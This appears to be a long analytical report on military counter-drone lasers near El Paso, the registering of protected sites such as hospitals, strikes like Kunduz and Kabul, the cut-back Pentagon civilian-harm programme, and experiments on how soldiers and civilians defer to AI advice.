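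Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave a different explanation, writing that the FAA and the military had "acted swiftly to address a cartel drone incursion" and that "the threat has been neutralized". Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, replied that this was "not what we in Congress have been told". Two unnamed government officials also disputed Duffy's account in The Intercept's *Officials Dispute Trump Explanation of El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026). Airlines had heard a third explanation, that the FAA could not predict where the government's own drones would fly.

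These accounts are partly compatible. One official told CBS News that the military had disabled at least one cartel drone that week. But the military counts more than a thousand drone incursions along the border each month, and none had previously closed a city's airport. The closure also appears tied to the scheduled safety meeting, since it would have expired the day after, on 21 February. Later public statements by the Pentagon and the FAA confirm their dispute over the laser. The report of a balloon still relies on unnamed officials, and the Associated Press later reported that the shot had not hit a target.

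None of these reports attributes the misidentification to AI. They also do not establish whether software labelled the object or an agent saw a small bright shape on a screen and took it for a drone.

### The second closure and the argument about coordination

About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles south-east of El Paso, used the same type of laser on a drone. The drone, which they considered "seemingly threatening", was in military airspace and belonged to CBP. The FAA closed more airspace, but this time the closure did not affect commercial flights.

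On 26 February, the day news of the second incident broke, senators questioned Mark Ditlevson, the nominee to run homeland defence at the Pentagon. "This was not a failure," he said of El Paso, according to Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026). He argued that 130i requires the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA but not to get its approval, that the two had exchanged technical data for more than 14 months, and that the Pentagon had notified the FAA before firing. Senator Tim Kaine answered that the notice had reportedly come minutes before the shot. Senator Jack Reed took the closure as proof that coordination had failed.

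Ditlevson was right about approval, but it is more doubtful that 14 months of contact amounted to coordination. In a letter asking three inspectors general to investigate, Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) wrote that, according to the FAA, the Pentagon had not supplied the data for a safety assessment. She also reported that Bedford had told a closed briefing "it was not well coordinated". She reads section 130i as requiring a joint "risk-based assessment" of the airspace before any use, but in the statute that phrase describes how the defence secretary chooses which sites to protect. The general duty to coordinate before acting supports her case better.

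Ditlevson's defence also has a gap, because section 130i covers soldiers and Defense Department personnel, and the agents who reportedly fired near Fort Bliss worked for Homeland Security. Their authority to fire would presumably have to come from section 124n, which requires a credible threat. Lending the agents the weapon also did not give them the FAA's information about nearby flights.

### Different errors, different missing information

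The two Texas shots went wrong in different ways. Near Fort Bliss, by most accounts, the agents mistook the type of object. Near Fort Hancock, the soldiers correctly identified a drone but did not know whose it was. A list of CBP's flights that day might have prevented the second mistake, but better drone recognition would not have.

| Needed before firing | Who is best placed to know | Near Fort Bliss | Near Fort Hancock |
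|---|---|---|---|
| What the object is | The crew with the sensors | Reportedly a balloon taken for a drone | A drone, correctly recognised |
| Whose it is | Every agency that flies drones | Reportedly assumed to be a cartel's | CBP's own, taken for a threat |
| Whether the shot endangers other aircraft | The FAA and the weapon's engineers | The FAA said it lacked the data | The FAA closed more airspace afterwards |

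The last row matters even if the first two answers are correct. Suppose the object near Fort Bliss had been a cartel drone, one kilometre away and 100 metres up. A laser beam that missed it would keep rising at the same angle and reach 1,000 metres after ten kilometres, a height airliners pass through as they descend to land. The beam weakens with distance, so it may do no damage there, but confirming that requires measurements of the laser and knowledge of the air traffic, which identifying the object as a drone does not provide.

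Telling the FAA a few minutes before a shot does not solve this. A controller warned that late can turn some aircraft away, but he cannot work out what the beam would do to the others. The engineers have to do that beforehand. The FAA also cannot judge how urgent a threat is without the military's intelligence. Without that intelligence or the laser data, it could do little but act cautiously, and as a result air ambulances had to fly to another city.

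### From the laser tests to the border restrictions

In early March, the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico (Ding, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*, 2026). Testers fired the laser at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 from several distances. A military spokesperson said that up to eight seconds of fire at the laser's maximum effective range caused no structural damage (Military Times, *US military eyes high-energy ‘laser dome’ for domestic air defense*, 2026).

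The assessment also relied on the weapon's automatic shut-off. Aaron Westman, a manager at its maker, AV, explained that each press of the fire button triggers a series of checks, any one of which can block the shot. The software checks, for example, that the laser points away from protected "keep-out" zones, that its subsystems are working and that it has locked on to a target. This is a sensible use of automation, because the software can only block a shot. But none of the checks he lists identifies the target, so a balloon outside the keep-out zones could pass them all.

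On 10 April the two agencies signed an agreement that allows the laser's use along the border. The FAA (2026) concluded that such systems "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The tests are good evidence of how the laser affects an airliner's skin at long range, but weaker evidence of how it would affect an air ambulance that descends much closer to it. The laser could also dazzle a pilot, even with a weak beam. Military Times points out that the agreement does not appear to settle who has the final say when military, CBP and FAA responsibilities overlap, which was the problem in February.

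In June, a House committee passed two amendments by Gabe Vasquez, a New Mexico congressman, to the annual defence bill, according to Lopez (2026) in *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*. If enacted, they would require an explanation of the El Paso airport closure and a report on how the Pentagon coordinates with Homeland Security and the FAA.

By September the laser was in regular use. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* reports that it brought down 11 drones in under two weeks, while drone activity at the border fell by 75 per cent. Both figures come from the military, which operates the laser. The laser may well have deterred smugglers, but it may also have pushed them to other stretches of the border or back to lorries, and two weeks is too short to tell.

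From 16 October the three departments involved in the February dispute jointly barred unauthorised drones from flying below 400 feet within about 1.15 miles of the border on the American side, according to *New temporary drone restriction set for U.S.-Mexico border* (Lopez, 2026). The rule changes the base rate, the share of drones that smugglers fly. Suppose smugglers fly 20 of the 100 drones along one stretch in a day, hobbyists and farmers fly 50, and government agencies fly 30. If all the hobbyists and farmers obey, the smugglers' share rises from 20 to 40 per cent.

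The other 60 per cent would then be the government's own drones. Because the restriction removes bystanders but does not solve the problem seen at Fort Hancock, shared flight plans become more important. The restriction also does not stop balloons, or farmers who fly drones without having read the notice. An unauthorised drone warrants investigation more than it did before October, but flying without permission does not by itself make it dangerous.

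Singsit (2026) reported in *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* that five federal departments agreed in November on a broader approach to coordination, including a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before it is deployed. Near El Paso, the technology had been deployed before it was evaluated.

### Combat tools under police rules

The laser is one of several military tools now in domestic use. In April the Pentagon's counter-drone task force announced that it had sent $20 million of equipment to the Mexican border in four months, including hand-held jammers and computerised riflescopes. It then announced $100 million to protect World Cup stadiums and fan zones in 11 cities. France used two lasers, each a tenth as powerful as the one in Texas, to guard the Paris region during the 2024 Olympics.

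There are good reasons to use military counter-drone weapons at home. A small drone can carry explosives into a crowd, and few police forces have had the means to stop one. In a city, the military's newer laser weapons may be safer than missiles because they leave less debris, and they cost far less per shot.

Cartels mostly use drones to carry drugs and watch border agents, as a Homeland Security official told Congress in 2025. These are crimes, but under the law-enforcement standard, smuggling alone does not justify a shot that could kill someone on the ground.

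The threshold for firing should also rise. Over a border city, a missed drone typically carries drugs, while a wrongful shot may endanger an air ambulance. If an agency borrows the equipment and keeps its wartime settings, the firing threshold will reflect the harm that errors cause in war rather than in the agency's own streets.

Police also have to consider things that a soldier in combat seldom does. A prosecutor may want the drone and its memory card intact, because a burnt wreck is poor evidence, and the operator may have a right to fly. For these reasons, 130i requires the Pentagon's rules to give due consideration to warning or identifying the operator first, when that is practicable and safe. It also limits the interception of communications to what is necessary for the action against the drone. The Pentagon must normally delete records of those communications within 180 days, whereas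 an intelligence analyst abroad would prefer to keep them because an old signal may identify a new target.

The same statute requires the Pentagon to publish reports on its counter-drone activity, including whether it improperly destroyed any unmanned aircraft and whether any of them was engaged in constitutionally protected activity, such as filming a protest. These reports could give the public a count of mistakes, which is missing for Maven and most other military software. The count may be incomplete, however, because it covers only actions under 130i against unmanned aircraft. It should include the CBP drone at Fort Hancock, but could well exclude a party balloon that border agents shot at with a borrowed laser.

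## How protected sites are registered, reported and checked

A list of CBP's flights might have prevented the laser shot near Fort Hancock. Armed forces keep a much larger list, called a no-strike list, of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other sites on the ground that they may not attack. A hospital is legally protected even if it isn't on the list, but an aircrew that doesn't know a building is a hospital might attack it.

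### From a building to an entry on the list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American process in detail, although newer rules have replaced it. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains databases of schools, religious sites and humanitarian facilities, and its medical centre does the same for hospitals. Other military and intelligence bodies can nominate sites. The State Department and allied forces should report where they operate, but the paper does not bind them. An analyst verifies each nomination, and the regional commander approves the list and sends it to the units that need it.

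A useful entry needs more than a single point on a map. A hospital may be 200 metres long, so a bomb that lands 80 metres from its recorded centre could still hit a ward. The instruction therefore asks for the building's outline. It also asks for an estimate of how long the occupants will stay, and requires protected sites to be located as accurately as targets.

Schools and clinics inside military bases need separate entries. Planners must assume that these buildings have a protected function unless they have confirmed otherwise, but this helps only once someone has identified the building as a school or clinic. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* attributes the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 to data that still classed the site as military about ten years after its conversion.

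The American instruction calls for frequent reviews of the list, but its only firm age limit applies to imagery. Imagery used to estimate collateral damage should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if a commander grants a waiver because intelligence shows no sign of change. According to a footnote, this limit does not set a schedule for updating the databases, so a planner could follow the rule and still be comparing a month-old photograph with a ten-year-old description of the building.

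### Notifications, liaison cells and the last check

Aid organisations can report their own sites and journeys to the armed forces, a practice called humanitarian notification or deconfliction. In many wars the UN's humanitarian office collects the details and passes them on. Elsewhere, organisations deal directly with a military liaison cell. They typically give a name, coordinates and a contact for a clinic, and the route, times and a description of the vehicles for a convoy.

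The liaison cell then has to get this information to the units that might fire. When the aid organisation gets an acknowledgement, it knows that an office has received its message, but not that a drone operator has seen it. Convoy details go out of date much faster than a clinic's coordinates. If a lorry breaks down for an hour, the rest of the timetable is wrong, and someone has to phone the liaison cell to correct it.

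Just before an attack, the crew or its headquarters should compare the target's position with the no-strike list and any notified movements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make everyone from commanders to weapons operators responsible for identifying protected sites near a target before they fire. In a sudden strike, this may be the only check.

### Kunduz, 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF counted 42 dead. It had sent the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan officials, most recently on 29 September, and the hospital was on the American no-strike list.

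US Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, traced how the information failed to reach the crew. The gunship had taken off more than an hour early to answer an emergency call, without a normal briefing or loading the no-strike list. In flight, a communications fault cut off its video and electronic messages. The crew then moved further away because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, and the greater distance made their targeting system less accurate.

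The crew's target was an Afghan intelligence building that local forces thought insurgents had occupied. When the crew entered its coordinates, the system pointed to an open field. They then looked for a building that matched a description from the ground and chose the hospital, which was several hundred metres from the real target.

The gunship's crew gave their headquarters the target building's coordinates about a minute before opening fire at 2:08. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's. MSF reached an American officer by phone at 2:20, but headquarters did not understand the mistake until 2:37, after the firing had stopped.

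Central Command disciplined 16 people and concluded that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. MSF disputed how long the attack had lasted and wanted an independent inquiry. Even on the military's own account, registration had worked. The failures were in getting the list to the aircraft and in comparing two sets of coordinates at headquarters. A short program can make that comparison without machine learning, measuring the distance between a target and every listed site in well under a second.

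### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 2024

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone strike in central Gaza killed seven people working for World Central Kitchen, an American food charity. They had just delivered food to a warehouse and were leaving in three cars. The charity had coordinated the journey with the Israeli military.

The Israeli military published its findings four days later. Drone operators had seen a gunman on one of the aid lorries, and officers came to believe gunmen had moved into the cars. One apparent weapon was probably a bag. The drone hit the three cars one after another within a few minutes. The charity's logos were on the roofs, but the operators could not see them at night. The approved plan had not reached the officers who directed the strike.

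Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, reviewed the case for the Australian government because one of the dead was Australian. He reported that armed local guards had accompanied the convoy, which helps explain the first suspicion. He found that Israel had not knowingly targeted the charity. He also found that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, had probably made the misidentification worse. The Israeli military dismissed two officers and accepted that the strike had broken its own procedures. World Central Kitchen called for an independent investigation.

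None of these inquiries attributed either attack to AI. Better emblem recognition would probably not have prevented the attacks, because neither crew could see the markings at night. A display of approved journeys might have helped in Gaza by showing that three cars were leaving the right warehouse at about the right time. Officers would then have known whose cars these were, though they would still have had to decide what to do about the supposed gunmen.

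### The American plan to reduce civilian harm

In August 2022 the Pentagon released its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which set 11 objectives and 133 actions to be completed by the end of September 2025. The plan covered every stage from gathering information about civilians to investigating mistakes. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the plan called for real-time maps of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. It also provided for "red teams", independent staff who challenge a target's identification before anyone fires.

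The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published its review of the plan in May. It found that the department had made progress up to February 2025, including new policies, training and updated doctrine, but had not fully completed any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the army secretary had proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the programme. The defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the work had stopped anyway.

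The staffing figures for the plan's main office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, come from the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name. The rest of the table follows the inspector general's review.

| Part of the plan | By early 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 40 people at the centre, with specialists at most commands | Nine at the centre by the end of September 2025; many commands reassigned their specialists |
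| Data platform for civilian-harm reports | Three of five test releases complete | The army stopped paying for it, and the department never received it |
| Steering committee of senior officials | Seven meetings in two years | No meeting between December 2024 and at least September 2025 |

There were problems besides the cuts. The inspector general found that the steering committee had waited until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which actions, and that its tool for tracking progress contained incomplete and inaccurate data. Slow hiring delayed other work. The Joint Staff had also not defined how confident intelligence staff must be before a commander can claim positive identification. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* on targeting terminology is classified.

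The review's main finding is that the data platform was on track for first use on 1 October 2025, but according to an appendix, it was still unusable when people tested it. So although the cuts ended work on the platform, it is less clear that it would otherwise have worked on time.

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan to comply with the law on civilian harm, arguing that the centre still had full-time staff, as the law requires. The inspector general replied that the law also gives the centre specific tasks, and warned that the department "may not comply" with its own mandatory policy. Just Security interprets the findings as evidence that the Pentagon is violating that policy and federal law. A former head of harm assessments at the centre called the review a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026), though he was one of the staff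 who lost their jobs.

Senior officers had wanted to keep much of the programme. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that in early 2025 nine commanders chose the mildest of three proposed cuts and two others asked for no cuts. Central Command warned in a memo that losing its 16 specialists would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. ProPublica also reports that the Pentagon may now partly revive the programme.

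The loss also matters after a strike, because unless someone identifies the record that misled one crew, another crew could rely on it. On the day the inspector general's review appeared, the top American commander in the Iran war said that his forces had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) cites two defence officials as saying that the centre's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

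### Using AI to find mistakes in the records

Software could check far more records than nine people can. It could compare new satellite images with old ones and alert an analyst when a playground appears inside a former barracks. It could also flag records nobody has reviewed for a year, or search maps, school websites and local news for clinics missing from the list.

False alarms do much less damage when software checks a list of protected sites than when it controls a weapon. Suppose a command lists 20,000 sites and 200 of them change use in a year. Software that detects 90 per cent of the changes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other sites will produce 180 real alerts and 990 false ones. Only about 15 per cent of the alerts are real, but an analyst who spends 15 minutes on each can check all 1,170 in about seven working weeks, which is little work for finding 180 outdated records.

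Comparing satellite images will not reveal a clinic that moves into an ordinary house without altering the outside. A search of public sources may find it, but those sources can be wrong. An enemy can also put a false school on an online map to protect an ammunition store. People still have to judge which sources to trust. During the American air campaign in Yemen in 2025, the Civilian Protection Center advised Central Command on how far it could rely on reports from local organisations.

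The centre has already built two relevant tools. One is a layer for the Maven Smart System that shows the civilian environment on the same map commanders use for operations. The other is an AI assistant that draws on the centre's guidance to help staff analyse civilian data. In a 2025 exercise called Scarlet Dragon, a pilot version connected to Maven cut the time civil affairs staff needed to validate such data by 97 per cent, according to the Department of War.

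This is the only test result the department gives for the tools, and it measures only speed. The department does not report how many sites the staff checked, how many errors they caught or how many they missed. A faster check helps if staff use the time saved to examine more sites, but it could do harm if they use it to approve more targets. No public test shows that either tool reliably finds outdated records or reduces civilian deaths.

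Commands may also struggle to use the tools they have. *NATO CIMIC Analysis and Assessment Capability* (2026), from the NATO-linked Civil-Military Cooperation Centre of Excellence, found that people widely describe Maven as "underused and poorly understood". It also warned that no analytical system can reliably support a commander without validated data. If nobody updated the civilian layer, commanders would still be working from outdated information, even with better software.

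The safest design lets software add a warning or pause an attack, but never remove a site from the protected list or declare a target clear. Even then, a crew may take the absence of a warning as permission to strike. If a city has 400 schools and clinics and the software finds 95 per cent of them, 20 are missing from the map. These are likely to be the newest and smallest, which older records may also have missed.

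The Arab Reform Initiative doubts that more accurate software alone would reduce civilian harm. It cites reports that Israeli forces have killed clearly marked medics and journalists, and that officers spent only 20 seconds approving an automated target. The objection is persuasive where commanders accept heavy civilian losses or ignore a marking they can see. It is weaker for Kunduz, where investigators concluded that the crew did not know they were firing at a hospital.

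### Can a register put sites in danger?

Armed groups can abuse a register by storing weapons in a listed clinic or reporting a command post as a school. But under the American instruction, a listed site can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, and a commander may then approve an attack. A hospital must normally first receive a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. Abuse can therefore delay an attack, though the delay also protects patients if the allegation of military use is false.

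Exposure is the harder problem, because anyone who wants to attack hospitals can use a list of them to choose targets. In Syria, the UN shared the coordinates of medical sites with Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition. Attacks hit several of these sites in 2019, and a UN inquiry found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out some of the attacks it examined. Some Syrian medical workers concluded that sharing their coordinates had made them less safe.

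The risk of registering depends on the type of site. A large city hospital is already on public maps, so notifying an army of its position reveals very little. A clinic hidden in a basement gives up its main protection, secrecy, when it registers, and a convoy that reports its route tells a hostile force where it will be and when. Software that searches public sources for unlisted clinics creates a similar danger without the clinics' consent, because the same search would help someone who wanted to bomb them.

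Aid organisations can reduce the risk of leaks by sending convoy details shortly before departure, but this leaves less time for the details to reach a drone crew. Armed forces can restrict who sees the full register and record each time someone opens it. They can also withhold the register from a unit and only warn it when a target is too close to a protected site. None of these measures can protect a clinic from a force that receives its coordinates legitimately and intends to attack it. In that case, notification is mainly useful as evidence, because a commander who received the coordinates will find it harder to claim that he did not know the clinic was there.

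## The person who approves: trust, time pressure and the power to refuse

A list of protected sites helps only if the officer who approves an attack trusts the list when the software labels a listed building a command post. Armed forces often point to this officer as the safeguard against software errors, but people who work with software can rely on it too much (automation bias) or reject output that is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

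The Patriot crews of 2003, whom the army had trained to trust their system, are a common example of automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the shooting down of Iran Air 655 as an example of algorithm aversion, because the ship's crew disregarded correct data from their own combat system. The example is imperfect because the crew seem to have misread the data or not looked at them, rather than distrusted them.

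### How a recommendation changes a judgement

An officer who sees an unlabelled radar track has to work out what it is. If the track is already labelled "probable attack drone", she is more likely to check whether the label is wrong, and to accept it if she finds no reason to reject it. Psychologists call this pull towards the first answer anchoring.

An officer makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong output, for example by firing at a microlight that the software has labelled a drone. She makes an error of omission when she does nothing about a real threat because the software raised no alert. Errors of omission are harder to study, because nothing on the screen marks the moment when she should have acted.

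A heavy workload makes both errors more likely. Suppose an analyst receives 80 target nominations in an eight-hour shift and needs 20 minutes to check each one against fresh imagery and a second source. She can check 24 of them, and has to approve the other 56 on the label alone, reject them unread or leave them for the next shift. A commander who is short of targets will not want her to reject them.

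Refusing also takes more work than approving. An officer who approves a target can cite the software's output, but one who refuses usually has to give a reason. If a learned model labelled a van as a target, she may have no reasoning to inspect, so she needs outside evidence that the van delivers bread. In practice, this can reverse the presumption of civilian status.

More accurate software can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The total number of errors may still fall. If software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its user catches 60 per cent of the mistakes, 4 per cent of cases end in error. If better software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and its user catches only 10 per cent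 of the mistakes, 1.8 per cent of cases end in error. But if snow or a new decoy raises the better software's error rate to 20 per cent and its user still catches only 10 per cent of the mistakes, 18 per cent of cases end in error.

Standing procedures can cause overreliance by telling staff to trust an output more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who follows them is obeying orders, so better individual judgement will not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this distinction between individual and organisational overreliance matters for Lavender, an Israeli system that generates target recommendations. They think early reports that officers had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept.

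### West Point cadets and the general public

Most experiments on automation bias have used civilians. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To match the cadets, they chose people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

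Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

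The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. In these rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice less than half as often as the public. They did so in 3.9 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

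The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets had chosen a military career, 72 per cent of them were men (against 43 per cent of the public), and they took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar.

They were also better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice from a source described as extensively tested, so some of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible. The gap in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But in the same analysis, a participant's background in AI did not significantly predict these errors, which is evidence against AI education as the explanation for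 the gap.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds respectively. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The published counts make this conclusion doubtful. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. The researchers count 229 rejections of correct advice. A cadet can reject correct advice only if his first answer was wrong, so the cadets would have to have started with a wrong answer in almost nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. That is implausible for people who got 77 per cent right in practice. The 229 probably include many rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right. If so, the study does not show how common algorithm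 aversion was in either group.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when their adviser was described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the description was uninformative because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random.

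About 45 per cent of the invited cadets took part, for a tiny amount of course credit, and the median participant finished in 12 minutes. No lives depended on their answers, and no superior was waiting for them. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

### What the earlier experiments found

For the public sample, Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft test to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The estimate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate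 how much they understand.

The curve shows how often people changed their answers, but not how often the change was a mistake. The advice was correct about half the time, so a person who ignored all of it would appear free of automation bias while missing every useful correction. Some other effects were small. Harder rounds raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by less than 2 points.

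The West Point results only partly fit the curve. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and switched less often, as the curve predicts for well-informed people. But within the combined sample, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far stronger deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 Americans online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second each. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified the missing symbol from memory, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

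The robot warned participants that it could make mistakes, but it did not analyse the pictures, and it disagreed with participants in half of the trials regardless of whether they were right. When it disagreed, the students changed their identification 58 per cent of the time and the online participants 67 per cent. Accuracy in those trials fell from 72 to 54 per cent for the students and from 65 to 41 per cent for the online participants. Both groups were somewhat more reluctant to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which offers civilians a little protection.

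Participants could not check the robot's opinion, because the symbol had gone and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could look at the wings again, which probably explains part of the difference between the studies. The measures also differ, because Holbrook and colleagues give the share of disagreements in which people gave way, whereas the West Point figures include rounds in which wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. If participants did as well in the easier rounds as they had in practice, wrong advice changed a correct answer about 35 per cent of the time for the public and 11 per cent for cadets.

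The drone experiments used a memory puzzle instead of real imagery, and the participants were not trained operators. The researchers say the task does not resemble how armed forces identify threats. The experiments are better evidence of how people behave when they are unsure and cannot check than of how often a drone crew would make the same mistake.

All these experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice, so they measured whether people would give up a judgement they had already made. Many military displays, including Maven's, show the software's label first. An analyst using one may never form their own judgement, so anchoring could be stronger in real use.

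### Advice from a familiar machine

Longer experience with a machine might make people more critical of its advice. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 62 American military cadets who spent three months in command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. Each cadet then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The option that killed the fewest people in total killed only civilians.

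The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets moved in that direction. The rate was almost the same with the robot adviser (20 of 41 cadets) as with the human one (10 of 21). The same adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer.

Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but cadets advised by the robot changed their answers as often as those advised by the human. An officer who says she distrusts AI may therefore still be influenced by its advice. The groups were small, however, and there was no control group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they were asked again. The dilemma also had no agreed correct answer, so the study measures influence but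 not error.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The official findings cited human error and did not attribute the choice of target to an AI recommendation, so the case illustrates how people can err without one.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American troops and scores of Afghans. American officials had intelligence that another attack was coming and would involve a white Toyota Corolla. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that analysts then saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound.

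They watched the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for about eight hours. Analysts wrongly decided that a package loaded into his car contained explosives, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Truthout.

A white Corolla in Kabul was weak evidence of an attack, because the city was full of them. The stop at the compound was stronger evidence, but only if the analysts were right about the compound. After that, they saw much that either an aid worker or a bomber might have done, such as loading packages and driving across the city, so it should hardly have changed their estimate. But they already suspected the driver, so confirmation bias made each event seem like further evidence against him.

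Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the Kabul drone strike and interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He found "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" but no violation of law or criminal negligence. His full report is classified. Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, report that he found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch.

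Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports Said's point that he had weeks to study the data, while the strike team had hours. That is a fair warning against hindsight. But the strike team still had eight hours, far longer than the 160 seconds available to the crew beside the runway, and the extra time did not save the family. The analysts spent it gathering more observations of a man they already suspected. They might have used it better if a colleague had been assigned to list innocent explanations and look for evidence of them.

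JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes the Central Command file on the strike as 66 redacted pages released after a lawsuit. According to the file, analysts reported within minutes that the strike might have killed civilians, and within three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead. In the hours after the strike, officials were still saying publicly that there were "no indications" of civilian harm.

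Said warned against drawing conclusions about the whole drone programme from a "very unique" strike, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises serious questions about the programme's methods. One case is not enough to estimate the error rate of strikes without AI, but it shows that people can reach the wrong decision even when they make every judgement themselves.

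Software that searched the video for people might have drawn attention to a child. But if it had been set to search for white Corollas, it could have strengthened the mistake even while identifying the cars accurately. Anna Greipl warns in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that users are likely to miss a system's misclassification when it matches their own assumptions. Her example is a system that mistakes the gait of a civilian with a disability for a sign of a threat.

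### What might help

Training has the most encouraging evidence, though it is indirect. The cadets were not randomly assigned to AI training, so selection or practice at the task could explain their results. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests a risk. If greater knowledge causes the changes in behaviour, a short course might raise beginners' chance of switching from 20 to 25 per cent without teaching them enough to bring it down to 16. A useful trial would train a randomly chosen half of a group, then count how often each half accepted wrong advice and refused correct advice.

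Displays could show how uncertain the software is. General warnings have had mixed results. Cadets followed an adviser less often when it was still in training, but most people still deferred to the robot after it said it could make mistakes. None of these experiments tested a separate confidence score for each target. Such scores could be more useful than a general warning, because an analyst could use them to decide which of her 80 nominations to check first. But they would have to be well calibrated, or she would check the wrong ones first.

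A popular remedy is to have AI systems explain their reasoning to users, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has a programme to develop such systems. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Citing a 2025 review, they report that the most effective designs encourage users to verify outputs independently.

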